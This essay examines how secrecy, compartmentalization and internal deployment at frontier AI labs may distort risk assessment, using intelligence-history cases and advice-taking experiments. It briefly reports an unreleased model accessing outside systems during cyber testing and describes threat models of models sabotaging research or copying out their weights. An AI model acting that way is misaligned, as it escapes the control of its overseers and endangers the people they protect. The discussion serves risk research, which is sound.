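# Secrecy and Compartmentalization in Frontier AI Labs: Effects on Risk Judgment

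## What frontier AI labs keep secret, and how they judge risk

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a lab trains, uses or releases a new model, its staff carry out a risk assessment, judging how likely the model is to cause serious harm and how bad the harm could be. Much of the evidence behind this assessment is confidential, and some of it is hidden even from the lab's own employees.

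Intelligence agencies have had rules like these for much longer than AI labs. Historians and psychologists who have studied these agencies suspect that secrecy can harm judgment. People who hold secrets may overrate the secret information, discount the views of people without access, and fail to combine what separate teams know. Whether anything similar happens in AI labs depends first on what the labs keep secret, from whom, and how they judge risk.

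### What stays secret, and from whom

The biggest secret at a frontier lab is usually its best model. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), and in August 2025 OpenAI was still holding back a model that had reached gold-medal level at the leading mathematics competition. People inside the companies have since come to disagree about the gap between internal and public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence for part of their claim, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version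 of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Labs also withhold their training methods and much of what they learn from testing. Sometimes the public finds out by accident, as when Anthropic exposed details of a coming model in an unsecured data store (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). In 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had toughened its vetting of papers, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the company puts a six-month embargo on work it considers strategic. DeepMind responded that it still shares a lot of research but that its policy has changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

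Selectively withholding findings matters more for risk than an embargo, which mostly slows down competitors. Researchers said in the same newspaper report that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If so, an outsider who reads only the published papers sees a skewed sample of what the lab knows.

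Secrecy inside a lab works much as it does in government. A clearance is a standing decision that a person may handle information up to some level of sensitivity. Even a cleared person gets a particular secret only if their own task requires it, a condition called need-to-know. Security staff "read in" each person they admit to a secret project, and everyone else stays out. Dividing information this way is called compartmentalization.

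OpenAI's version is called "tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only people cleared for a project get access to its information, and the restrictions cover code, data and conversations between teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. One person complained that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that the company had since begun giving people access to the particular things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentions frustrated teams and slower collaboration.

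These three articles all repeat one Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, so they count as a single account. None of them covers the most relevant detail here, which is whether the staff who tested o1 for dangers could see everything they needed.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025 after about a year, described working there in *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on his site calv.info. He writes that nearly all communication ran on the chat program Slack, with "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions". He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and he regularly saw news about the company in the press before anyone had announced it internally. But he also says people moved easily between teams. When the group building the coding tool Codex asked for experienced engineers from the ChatGPT side, two arrived the next day. OpenAI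 probably restricted some projects more tightly than others.

Anthropic has put more of its rules in writing. The security plans on its website (Anthropic, 2026), first set out in October 2024, include several clearance levels and role-based permissions that govern who may see training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). The plans describe controls the company planned or already had, but give little idea of how restrictive the compartments feel to the people working in them.

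Meta founded a separate superintelligence lab in 2025. Staff need badges with special privileges and must pass two layers of security to enter it, Huang reports in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, published by Sources, gives a first-hand account of the restricted area. The Decoder reports that the team works almost entirely in isolation from the rest of the company and that Meta kept the project's strategy secret internally. This evidence concerns physical access and company structure, and doesn't show who at Meta reads the results of safety tests.

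Outside testers depend on what a lab chooses to share. They may question a model without learning how the lab trained it, or read a report with passages missing. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, objects to relying on private tests by a few select organisations just before release, because nobody else can scrutinise the process.

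### Why labs keep secrets

Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy, the most concrete being to prevent theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. McKay cites the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in the US with stealing AI trade secrets.

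OpenAI tightened its rules faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model to imitate the answers of another. Limiting what each employee can access does little to prevent distillation, because the imitator needs only the answers that any customer can get. It is a better defence against an employee who copies code or a hacker who takes over one employee's account. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by City AM instead said the company wanted to lead the industry in security, and OpenAI denied that it was responding to any specific breach.

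Labs also keep information secret to prevent misuse, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapons task could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, lists public safety as a ground for redaction (removing confidential material before publication), along with legal duties, privacy and the protection of intellectual property. METR wants more openness but concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and that hiding a model's existence gives some protection.

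Competition also gives labs a reason for secrecy. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a lab if rivals do not have it, so the incentive to keep such models internal grows with their ability. This motive is hard for outsiders to separate from the others, because the details of a training method are both a trade secret and a target for spies.

Compartmentalization can also be a safety measure. Anthropic recommends that developers use it to limit their AI models' opportunities to sabotage company work. For more capable models, it recommends controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how those models are used. If secrecy does damage judgment, one has to weigh the damage against benefits like these.

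### How a lab assesses the risk of a model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies for managing severe risks from their models by December 2025. The policies differ a good deal, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that lab practice often fits poorly with established risk management standards, which cover planning and then identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risks. Still, most labs follow a recognisable sequence of steps, and at each step somebody may lack information.

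Lab staff choose which dangers to plan for by writing threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, the most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds for such dangers, meaning levels of ability at which the lab must take further action. OpenAI's two thresholds are High, for models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, for models that could create unprecedented routes to harm. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Often no one person has all the knowledge needed to set a good threshold. For example, a virologist who knows which steps in making a pathogen are hard may work outside the lab and not know what the newest model can do, and the lab's own researchers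 may not know the virology.

**Testing.** Evaluators then try to find out what the model can do at its best. This is hard because a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools or more attempts. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing, or taking many answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Anthropic did not attribute the gap to secrecy, but compartmentalization could easily produce the same gap if evaluators aren't told what another team has learned about getting more out of a model.

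Outsiders can have trouble learning even who assesses risk at a lab. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

**Comparing the results with the thresholds.** Sometimes the evidence supports a fairly definite finding. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Other cases are less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but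 said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. When tests leave that much room for judgment, the conclusion depends heavily on whom the lab asks, and only people with access to the evidence can give an informed opinion.

**Judging the safeguards.** A model's dangerous ability may be tolerable if the lab can prevent theft of the weights and misuse by users. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. Security arrangements are among the things a lab has most reason to hide, so outside experts in breaking such defences will often have only a general description of them, and employees on other teams may have no more than that.

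Anthropic's policy gives the most detailed account of how a risk report is written. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The company then asks their colleagues to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually consults trusted outsiders as well. This process produces several versions of the report.

| Reader | What the reader gets under Anthropic's policy |
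|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, the internal feedback and any outside feedback available |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the decision and the internal feedback, after approval |
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report |
| External reviewers, when the company engages them | A report with only legally necessary redactions; different reviewers may get different sections |
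| The public | A redacted report that discloses each redaction |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside management that can elect directors. Under these rules, Anthropic shares its conclusions fairly widely among its staff. But even a full report is a summary, and its readers may not have access to the underlying experiments and code.

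At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on both the risk assessment and what to do about the model. The board and the trust learn of it afterwards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. Senior leaders have the widest formal access to information, but they depend on what others choose to show them.

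Labs also lack information about their rivals. A lab may argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, and if it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Making this argument requires comparing the model with other labs' current and future models, the strongest of which are secret. Similarly, some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do, and it concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether those conditions hold.

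### When the strongest models stay inside

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. METR argues that a powerful AI model can be dangerous before release, because thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company. Safety policies long concentrated on release, which makes sense for a product like a car, where the danger begins when customers drive it.

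In the summer of 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed systems outside the company during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

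The rules have begun to cover this earlier stage. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. However, the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so if its staff misjudge the model, no outsider could tell that an analysis is due.

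The quality of a lab's judgment is so important for internal deployment mainly because the lab's assessment of an internal model may be almost the only one there is. Once a model is public, large numbers of people start finding things its developer missed. Keeping models internal could become normal, since Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

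Several employees of frontier labs also told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. They may be right, but anonymous complaints do not prove that the executives are wrong, much less that secrecy is the cause. Access to secrets could just as well improve executives' judgment, since insiders are the ones who have seen the tests. It therefore remains an open question whether secrecy around frontier models makes labs judge risk worse than they would if more people could see the evidence and argue with it.

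## Giving information extra weight because it is secret

A lab could misjudge risk even if everyone who needed the evidence had it, because people may trust confidential evidence too much. Psychologists use the term "secrecy heuristic" for the habit of judging information to be better because it is secret. This rule of thumb is sometimes sound, and it causes errors only when people give a secret more weight than its quality deserves.

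### When secrecy is a sign of quality

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) offers three reasons why people might learn to trust secrets. Richey (2013) summarises them for intelligence analysts in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* Secret information is sometimes better, especially where rivals are trying to outwit each other. People also know from experience that what others hide tends to be interesting. And governments go to great lengths to collect and guard secrets, which makes the secrets look valuable.

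Only the first of these bears directly on whether a secret is true. A foreign minister's private letter may well be more honest than a speech the minister knew enemies would hear. Spies are also expensive, so if an agency keeps paying one, it has probably found the reports useful. But an agency has to pay for access before it knows whether the information will be right, and an adversary who discovers the channel can use it to pass on lies.

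A classification stamp is weaker evidence that information is accurate than how hard the information was to obtain. Officials classify a document because disclosing it would do harm, and a false report can be as harmful to disclose as a true one. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained algorithms on nearly a million US State Department cables from the 1970s. The algorithms used features such as whether a cable concerned military operations, international negotiations or high-level communications, and identified 90% of the classified cables with under 11% false positives. So the stamp mostly reflects what a cable is about, which anyone reading it can already see. The researchers also found long-standing problems in how officials identified sensitive information, and called for research on how far officials agree about what to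 classify. If officials often disagree, whether a cable is stamped depends partly on who handled it.

### How much weight is too much

Suppose a lab's assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and then a test gives a reassuring result. How much they should lower that estimate depends on the test's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reassuring result if the model has the capability, divided by the probability if it does not. If the test gives a reassuring result for 45% of models that have the capability and 90% of models that lack it, the ratio is 45/90, or 1/2.

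Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is a probability of 1/9, or about 11%.

Now suppose the assessors treat the same test as stronger than it is, with a ratio of 1/5, because it is internal and secret:

1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, which is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%.

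If the lab added safeguards whenever the chance was above 10%, it would add them in the first case but not in the second. The gap also grows with more evidence, as the table shows.

| Evidence, starting from a 20% chance | Correct weight | Inflated weight |
|---|---|---|
| One reassuring test (ratio 1/2, treated as 1/5) | 11% | 5% |
| Three independent reassuring tests of the same kind | 3% | 0.2% |
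| One alarming test (ratio 2, treated as 5) | 33% | 56% |

Overrating secrets makes people overreact to whatever the secret evidence shows. The last row matters because an alarming internal result would leave a lab too worried, not complacent.

A ratio of 1/5 could also be right if the test gave a falsely reassuring result for only 18% of the models that have the capability, instead of 45%. An internal test might be that good if the evaluators had many more attempts than an outsider would, or a version of the model without its usual refusals. The assessors could then cite those advantages to justify the extra weight. They would be wrong to move from 1/2 to 1/5 only because the result is confidential.

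### Experiments with secret and public labels

Travers, Van Boven and Judd ran three experiments on whether labeling information secret is enough on its own to change people's judgment. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports that in the first experiment, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates weighed secret information more heavily than public information.

The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. According to *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013), the State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's paper opposed it. The experimenters told some participants that the first paper had been classified and told others that the second had been. Each paper was labeled secret for some participants and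 public for others, so a difference in writing quality could not produce the result.

On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of the secret paper's information at 7.46 on average and the public paper's at 6.93. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, according to Richey, but it is small, about a twentieth of the scale's range. The researchers' own article for a general audience, The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, makes the effect sound stronger, saying that most people thought whichever document had been "classified" was more accurate and better reasoned. Both can be true if many people rated the secret paper only slightly higher.

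In the third experiment, participants read a real National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told that it had been secret and for the council's exclusive use until its recent declassification, and others that it had always been public. The first group thought the memo was more useful, important and accurate, and that the council's actions based on it were wiser. People who rated the information highly tended to rate the decision highly too. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 and a p-value of 0.003, which together imply a sample of only about 50 people.

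These results show that the label shifts judgment, but less clearly that the shift is an error. A commenter on Richey's article signed as Dick Heuer, the name of a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. The commenter asks what evidence there is that trusting secret information more is wrong, and argues that calling the preference a bias would require showing that the unclassified information is more likely to be correct.

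Heuer is right that the experiments didn't establish how accurate the papers on Peru and Taiwan were, so we can't tell which group's ratings were closer to the truth. But his test is too demanding. People could overrate secret reports even if those reports were more accurate on average, just as the assessors in the example above would be wrong to use 1/5 even though the test deserved some weight. Another commenter argues that favouring secrets works only as long as secrecy goes along with reliability, and that officials weaken this connection whenever they classify things just to be safe. That point seems to me more useful for judging the label.

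### Do professional analysts do the same?

People who work in intelligence have long said that their colleagues favour secrets. Mercado (2005), in *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in the CIA's journal, complains that too many officers and policymakers assume that information acquired covertly is better. Mercado thinks open sources often equal or surpass it, even on terrorism and weapons proliferation. National Intelligence University (2023) also describes a strong preference for classified information across the US agencies, and says it sometimes makes their analysis less accurate. Both are informed opinions, and neither measures how much extra weight analysts give to secret information.

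Experiments on analysts disagree. Pedersen and Jansen's *Seduced by Secrecy – Perplexed by Complexity* (2019) tested intelligence professionals and students of intelligence using invented scenarios. According to van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, the participants gave more weight to secret information than to open-source information, but the effect disappeared when the problems were less complex. A plausible explanation is that people judge evidence directly when they can follow it and rely on the secrecy label when they can't. If so, the result is worrying for AI risk assessment, where the problems are rarely simple.

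Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, took a more abstract approach. NATO countries commonly grade intelligence with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A report graded A3 comes from a completely reliable source and is possibly true. The researchers gave professional analysts only descriptions of this kind, with no report to read.

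This is a harder test of the heuristic than the fighter-jet papers. An analyst who already knows how reliable the source is and how credible the information is has little reason to consider its classification, so giving secret information extra weight is more likely to be a mistake. Van Gerwen and colleagues reported finding no preference for secret information.

Mandel and colleagues tested only small groups of analysts, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The fairest reading is probably that the label has little influence on professionals who have explicit grades in front of them, and may have more influence when they face a complicated problem without grades.

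### Israel's prized source in 1973

On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took it almost completely by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen the two armies massing, but its analysts thought the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. Until the last day, its head, Eli Zeira, considered war unlikely.

This judgment was based on a theory that Israelis came to call "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory relied largely on secret documents from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser and an aide to his successor, Sadat. Marwan worked for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and few agencies have ever had a source so close to an enemy's leader.

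The documents were good evidence of what Sadat thought when he asked the Soviet Union for the weapons. But in October 1972 he told his generals that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had. From then on the documents should have counted for much less, but the analysts kept relying on the theory they had built from them. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed this persistence for much of the failure.

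Historians still argue about Marwan's loyalty. Zeira and the historian Ahron Bregman have maintained that he was a double agent who helped Egypt deceive Israel. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, considers him a genuine spy and puts more of the blame on Zeira and his senior analysts. Bar-Joseph points out that Marwan also reported Sadat's change of mind and, on the night before the attack, met the head of the Mossad in London and warned him that war would start the next day. The start time Marwan gave was off by a few hours.

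The two accounts have different implications for the secrecy heuristic. If Marwan was deceiving Israel, the analysts trusted a secret source they should have suspected. They may not have suspected him because his early documents fitted the Concept. In an experiment by Whitesmith, which van Gerwen and colleagues describe, participants from a university and several government departments were most likely to consider deception when information contradicted what they already believed. If Marwan was genuine, the analysts' mistake was to keep relying on his older secrets while discounting his newer ones. That looks more like attachment to a theory than excessive respect for secrecy, since the newer reports were just as secret.

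Another of Bar-Joseph's claims fits the heuristic better. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt that its leaders expected to warn them of war. According to Bar-Joseph, some leaders took comfort from the devices' silence without knowing that Zeira had not switched them on when it mattered. If he is right, they gave great weight to a secret source without finding out whether it was working, while the tanks along the Suez Canal were in plain view. But one case cannot show that they would have trusted the source less if it had not been secret.

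### Counterparts in AI labs

Staff at a frontier lab have plenty of evidence that they could give extra weight because it is secret. They see the results of internal tests, they know how the company trained its models, and some of them use unreleased models every day. Much of this evidence deserves extra weight for other reasons. Someone who has worked with a new model for a month knows things about it that no outsider can, and public evidence is often about an older, weaker model.

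But secrecy is a poorer sign of a result's quality in a lab than in an intelligence agency. The lab's own staff produced the result rather than getting it from a spy, and the company keeps it confidential to prevent theft or misuse or to stay ahead of competitors, whether or not the test was any good. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its in-house evaluations had lacked basic techniques. When evaluators don't draw out a model's full abilities, they will often get a reassuring result even if the model has the dangerous capability, so the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than the staff may suppose.

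Experience with unreleased models is harder to weigh because it usually comes without a record of how often judgments based on it were right. An engineer who has watched a model fail at a task for weeks has learned a lot about the prompts and tools they tried, but less about what a determined expert could get the model to do. The engineer may also trust the impression for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as having helped build the model. It would be useful to know which reason applies, because publishing a test ends its secrecy without reducing its creators' attachment to it.

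The third fighter-jet experiment suggests that secrecy might also affect people who judge a lab's decisions. Anthropic's board, for instance, receives the risk report after the chief executive has approved it. Its members could view a decision to go ahead more favorably because it rests on confidential testing, much as participants viewed the National Security Council more favorably. This is speculation based on a study of foreign policy. Overrating secrets is different from the fault Daniel Ellsberg described to Henry Kissinger, when he warned that people with clearances stop listening to people without them, though someone could easily have both faults.

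The nearest evidence from a technical field comes from an experiment by van Gerwen and colleagues. They gave 57 master's students eight Dutch National Cyber Security Centre reports on software vulnerabilities, and varied whether the final recommendation supposedly came from a human expert or an AI. Participants disagreed more often with the recommendations they thought came from an AI. So a label can affect how people judge a technical risk, at least among students, but the experiment did not test secrecy labels.

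Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the secrecy heuristic among the staff of AI labs, though one would not be very hard to design. Researchers could collect test reports on past models for which later evidence has settled whether the model had the tested capability. Some of these reports will have started as confidential memos and become public later. For these, the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that the report was an internal memo and the other half that the lab has published it, without revealing which model it concerned.

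Each participant would estimate the probability that the model had the capability before and after reading the report. Converting both estimates to odds and dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio the person used. If staff use more extreme ratios for the memos than for the same reports with a public label, the label is affecting them. To find out whether this is a mistake, the researchers would compare those ratios with how often such tests gave reassuring results for models that turned out to have the capability and for models that did not.

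The reports should come from both the participants' own lab and others, to separate the effect of secrecy from that of pride in one's own work. They should also include both simple and complex cases, because of Pedersen and Jansen's result. The experiment would need many people, or many judgments from each, since an effect as small as the one in the Peru experiment is easy to miss. The hardest part may be finding past models whose dangerous capabilities are no longer in dispute.

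## Discounting people who lack access

An insider can weigh every secret correctly and still judge badly by ignoring good advice from people who haven't seen the secrets. The best-known description of this fault comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a Vietnam War analyst who had worked for the Pentagon and the research institute RAND. In late 1968 he described it to Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints the conversation from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

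Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated by so much new information. Almost at once, he would also feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without it. After about two weeks, he would get used to the daily reading, forget he had ever lacked it, and start to think that everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how much the secret material left out and how often it was wrong.

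In the meantime he would find it very hard to learn from anybody without the clearances. An insider who listens to an outsider keeps wondering what that person would say if they knew the secrets. Insiders can't ask without revealing them, so they have to guess every time. Ellsberg said this is so tiring that people eventually "just stop listening". Insiders also have to hide what they know, so they come to treat the conversation as a way of managing what the other person believes.

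This is one man's testimony, published more than thirty years after the conversation. Ellsberg had also leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, so he was not a neutral witness on official secrecy. But he says he saw the change in himself as well as in his superiors and colleagues. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets*, by a trained military intelligence officer with a clearance since 1991, endorses the warning and says it could apply to any non-public information, which would include a lab's.

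Some advice doesn't depend on the facts an outsider lacks, so an insider can judge it without guessing what the outsider would say if they knew those facts. Suppose an outside reviewer tells a lab that ten attempts per task are too few to show what a model can do. The lab's staff can check that directly. If the reviewer instead says that current models are too weak to be dangerous, the staff may know that this is out of date. Sorting advice this way is less work than the exercise Ellsberg described, and it lets an insider reject one claim without dismissing the person who made it.

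### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise. They then calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an insider puts the chance of some catastrophe at 2%, hears 20% from an outside reviewer, and settles on 5%:

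(5 − 2) / (20 − 2) = 3/18, or about 0.17.

Whether 0.17 is too low depends on how accurate the insider and the outsider are. If their errors are independent and neither consistently estimates too high or too low, the best weight for the outsider's advice is A²/(A² + B²), where A is the typical size of the insider's errors and B is the typical size of the outsider's. If they are equally accurate, each should get a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.17 is right if the outsider's errors are typically about 2.2 times as large as the insider's.

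When probabilities are small, the choice of scale also matters. The insider's move from 2% to 5% more than doubles the odds, and on a log-odds scale it gives the advice a weight of 0.38. Equal weighting would produce 11% on the ordinary scale and about 7% on the log-odds scale, so a lab that adds safeguards above 10% would act only in the first case. Most of the experiments avoid this problem because they ask about quantities such as dates and prices.

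### Experiments on taking advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinions. In their first study, 25 students estimating historical dates gave the advice a weight of 0.29, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which combined 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants.

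Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a similar study with 30 students, who answered questions such as when the Suez Canal opened. They gave other students' estimates an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Even so, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have been about 0.44, but that using it would have improved accuracy by only a few percent more. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice any weight at all. If this holds for experts, an insider who stops listening to outsiders loses far more accuracy than one who gives them too little weight.

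| Who was judging, or whose advice it was | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Average across all datasets (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.39 |
| Adviser described in ways that suggest low quality (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.32 |
| Adviser described in ways that suggest high quality (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.48 |
| More knowledgeable half of participants (Yaniv) | 0.20 |
| Less knowledgeable half of participants (Yaniv) | 0.33 |
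| People who had just recalled having power (See and colleagues) | 0.19 |
| People who had just recalled lacking power (See and colleagues) | 0.28 |

Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants were partly right to discount advice, since they had less to gain from it. In his second study, advice reduced their errors by 6%, compared with 27% for the others. But they were especially dismissive of estimates far from their own, giving them a weight of only 0.17. According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders can't argue against insiders' reasons without seeing them.

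The figures on power come from *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars, then wrote about a time when they had or lacked power. Those who recalled having power were more confident and moved their estimates less toward the advice they were given, even though it was always correct to the nearest dollar. In a later experiment with advice of ordinary quality, those who recalled having power made larger final errors, but the difference fell short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.086). In labs, the people with the widest access, such as chief executives, usually also have the most power, so if they ignore outsiders, it will be hard to tell whether access or power is responsible.

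*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) varied access to information, which none of the experiments so far did. In its second study, 89 participants estimated the calories in various foods and were shown six other people's estimates for each one. Some participants saw the name of the food and the rest saw only a letter. Those who saw the name were more confident but less accurate, with an average error of 76 calories, against 66 for those who saw only a letter. A plain average of the six estimates would have been off by only about 54 calories.

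So extra information can make people worse at using what others know. But this differs from Ellsberg's situation because all the advisers knew the name of the food. The participants also knew little themselves, whereas a lab's test results are usually more informative than a student's guess about a bowl of rice.

*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) varied who uncovered the information. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, using two sets of random draws. Sometimes they made both sets themselves, and sometimes a partner made one of them. In an experiment with 500 people in Chennai, India, participants had to learn about their partner's draws by talking, and their guesses responded 54% less to those draws than to their own. The gap did not shrink when the experimenter reported the partner's draws directly. In an online experiment with 4,489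 people, the gap was 17%, and most participants believed they had treated both sets the same. When they no longer had to click a button to make their own draws, the gap shrank to 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Participants in this experiment had no good reason to discount their partner's draws, which were as informative as their own. The result suggests that a lab's evaluators might underrate an outside group's test, even after reading it in full, simply because they didn't run it themselves.

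Researchers could test Ellsberg's claim directly by giving some participants a private file and telling them that their adviser had not seen it. Half of these participants would get a useful file, and half would get an irrelevant one. If people with an irrelevant file moved less toward the advice than people with no file, access itself would be causing the discounting.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

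In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* recounts that the Bush administration cited the agencies' assessments in making its case for war. In November, UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq for the first time since 1998.

The inspectors lacked the agencies' secret information, but they could visit sites in person. A later review on the CIA's website found that the agencies' analysis had relied heavily on information from before late 1998, so by early 2003 the inspectors had much more recent evidence about many sites than the agencies.

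On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. On 16 March, days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Iraq was doing.

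A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, usually called the WMD Commission, later examined the agencies' work on Iraq and called it "a major intelligence failure". It criticized how analysts reached and communicated their conclusions, as well as the conclusions themselves for being wrong. According to a news report on Global Policy Forum's website, the commission found that UN inspectors had tested and disproved every piece of new evidence before the invasion, and that the administration and the agencies had routinely dismissed the inspectors' work.

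Britain made a similar mistake. Members of the Butler Review, an official inquiry into British intelligence, were "surprised" that nobody in government reassessed the intelligence when the inspectors failed to find weapons, according to a commentary by the Acronym Institute. A steady stream of weak reports about Iraqi concealment had persuaded some British officials that more skilful inspectors would find something.

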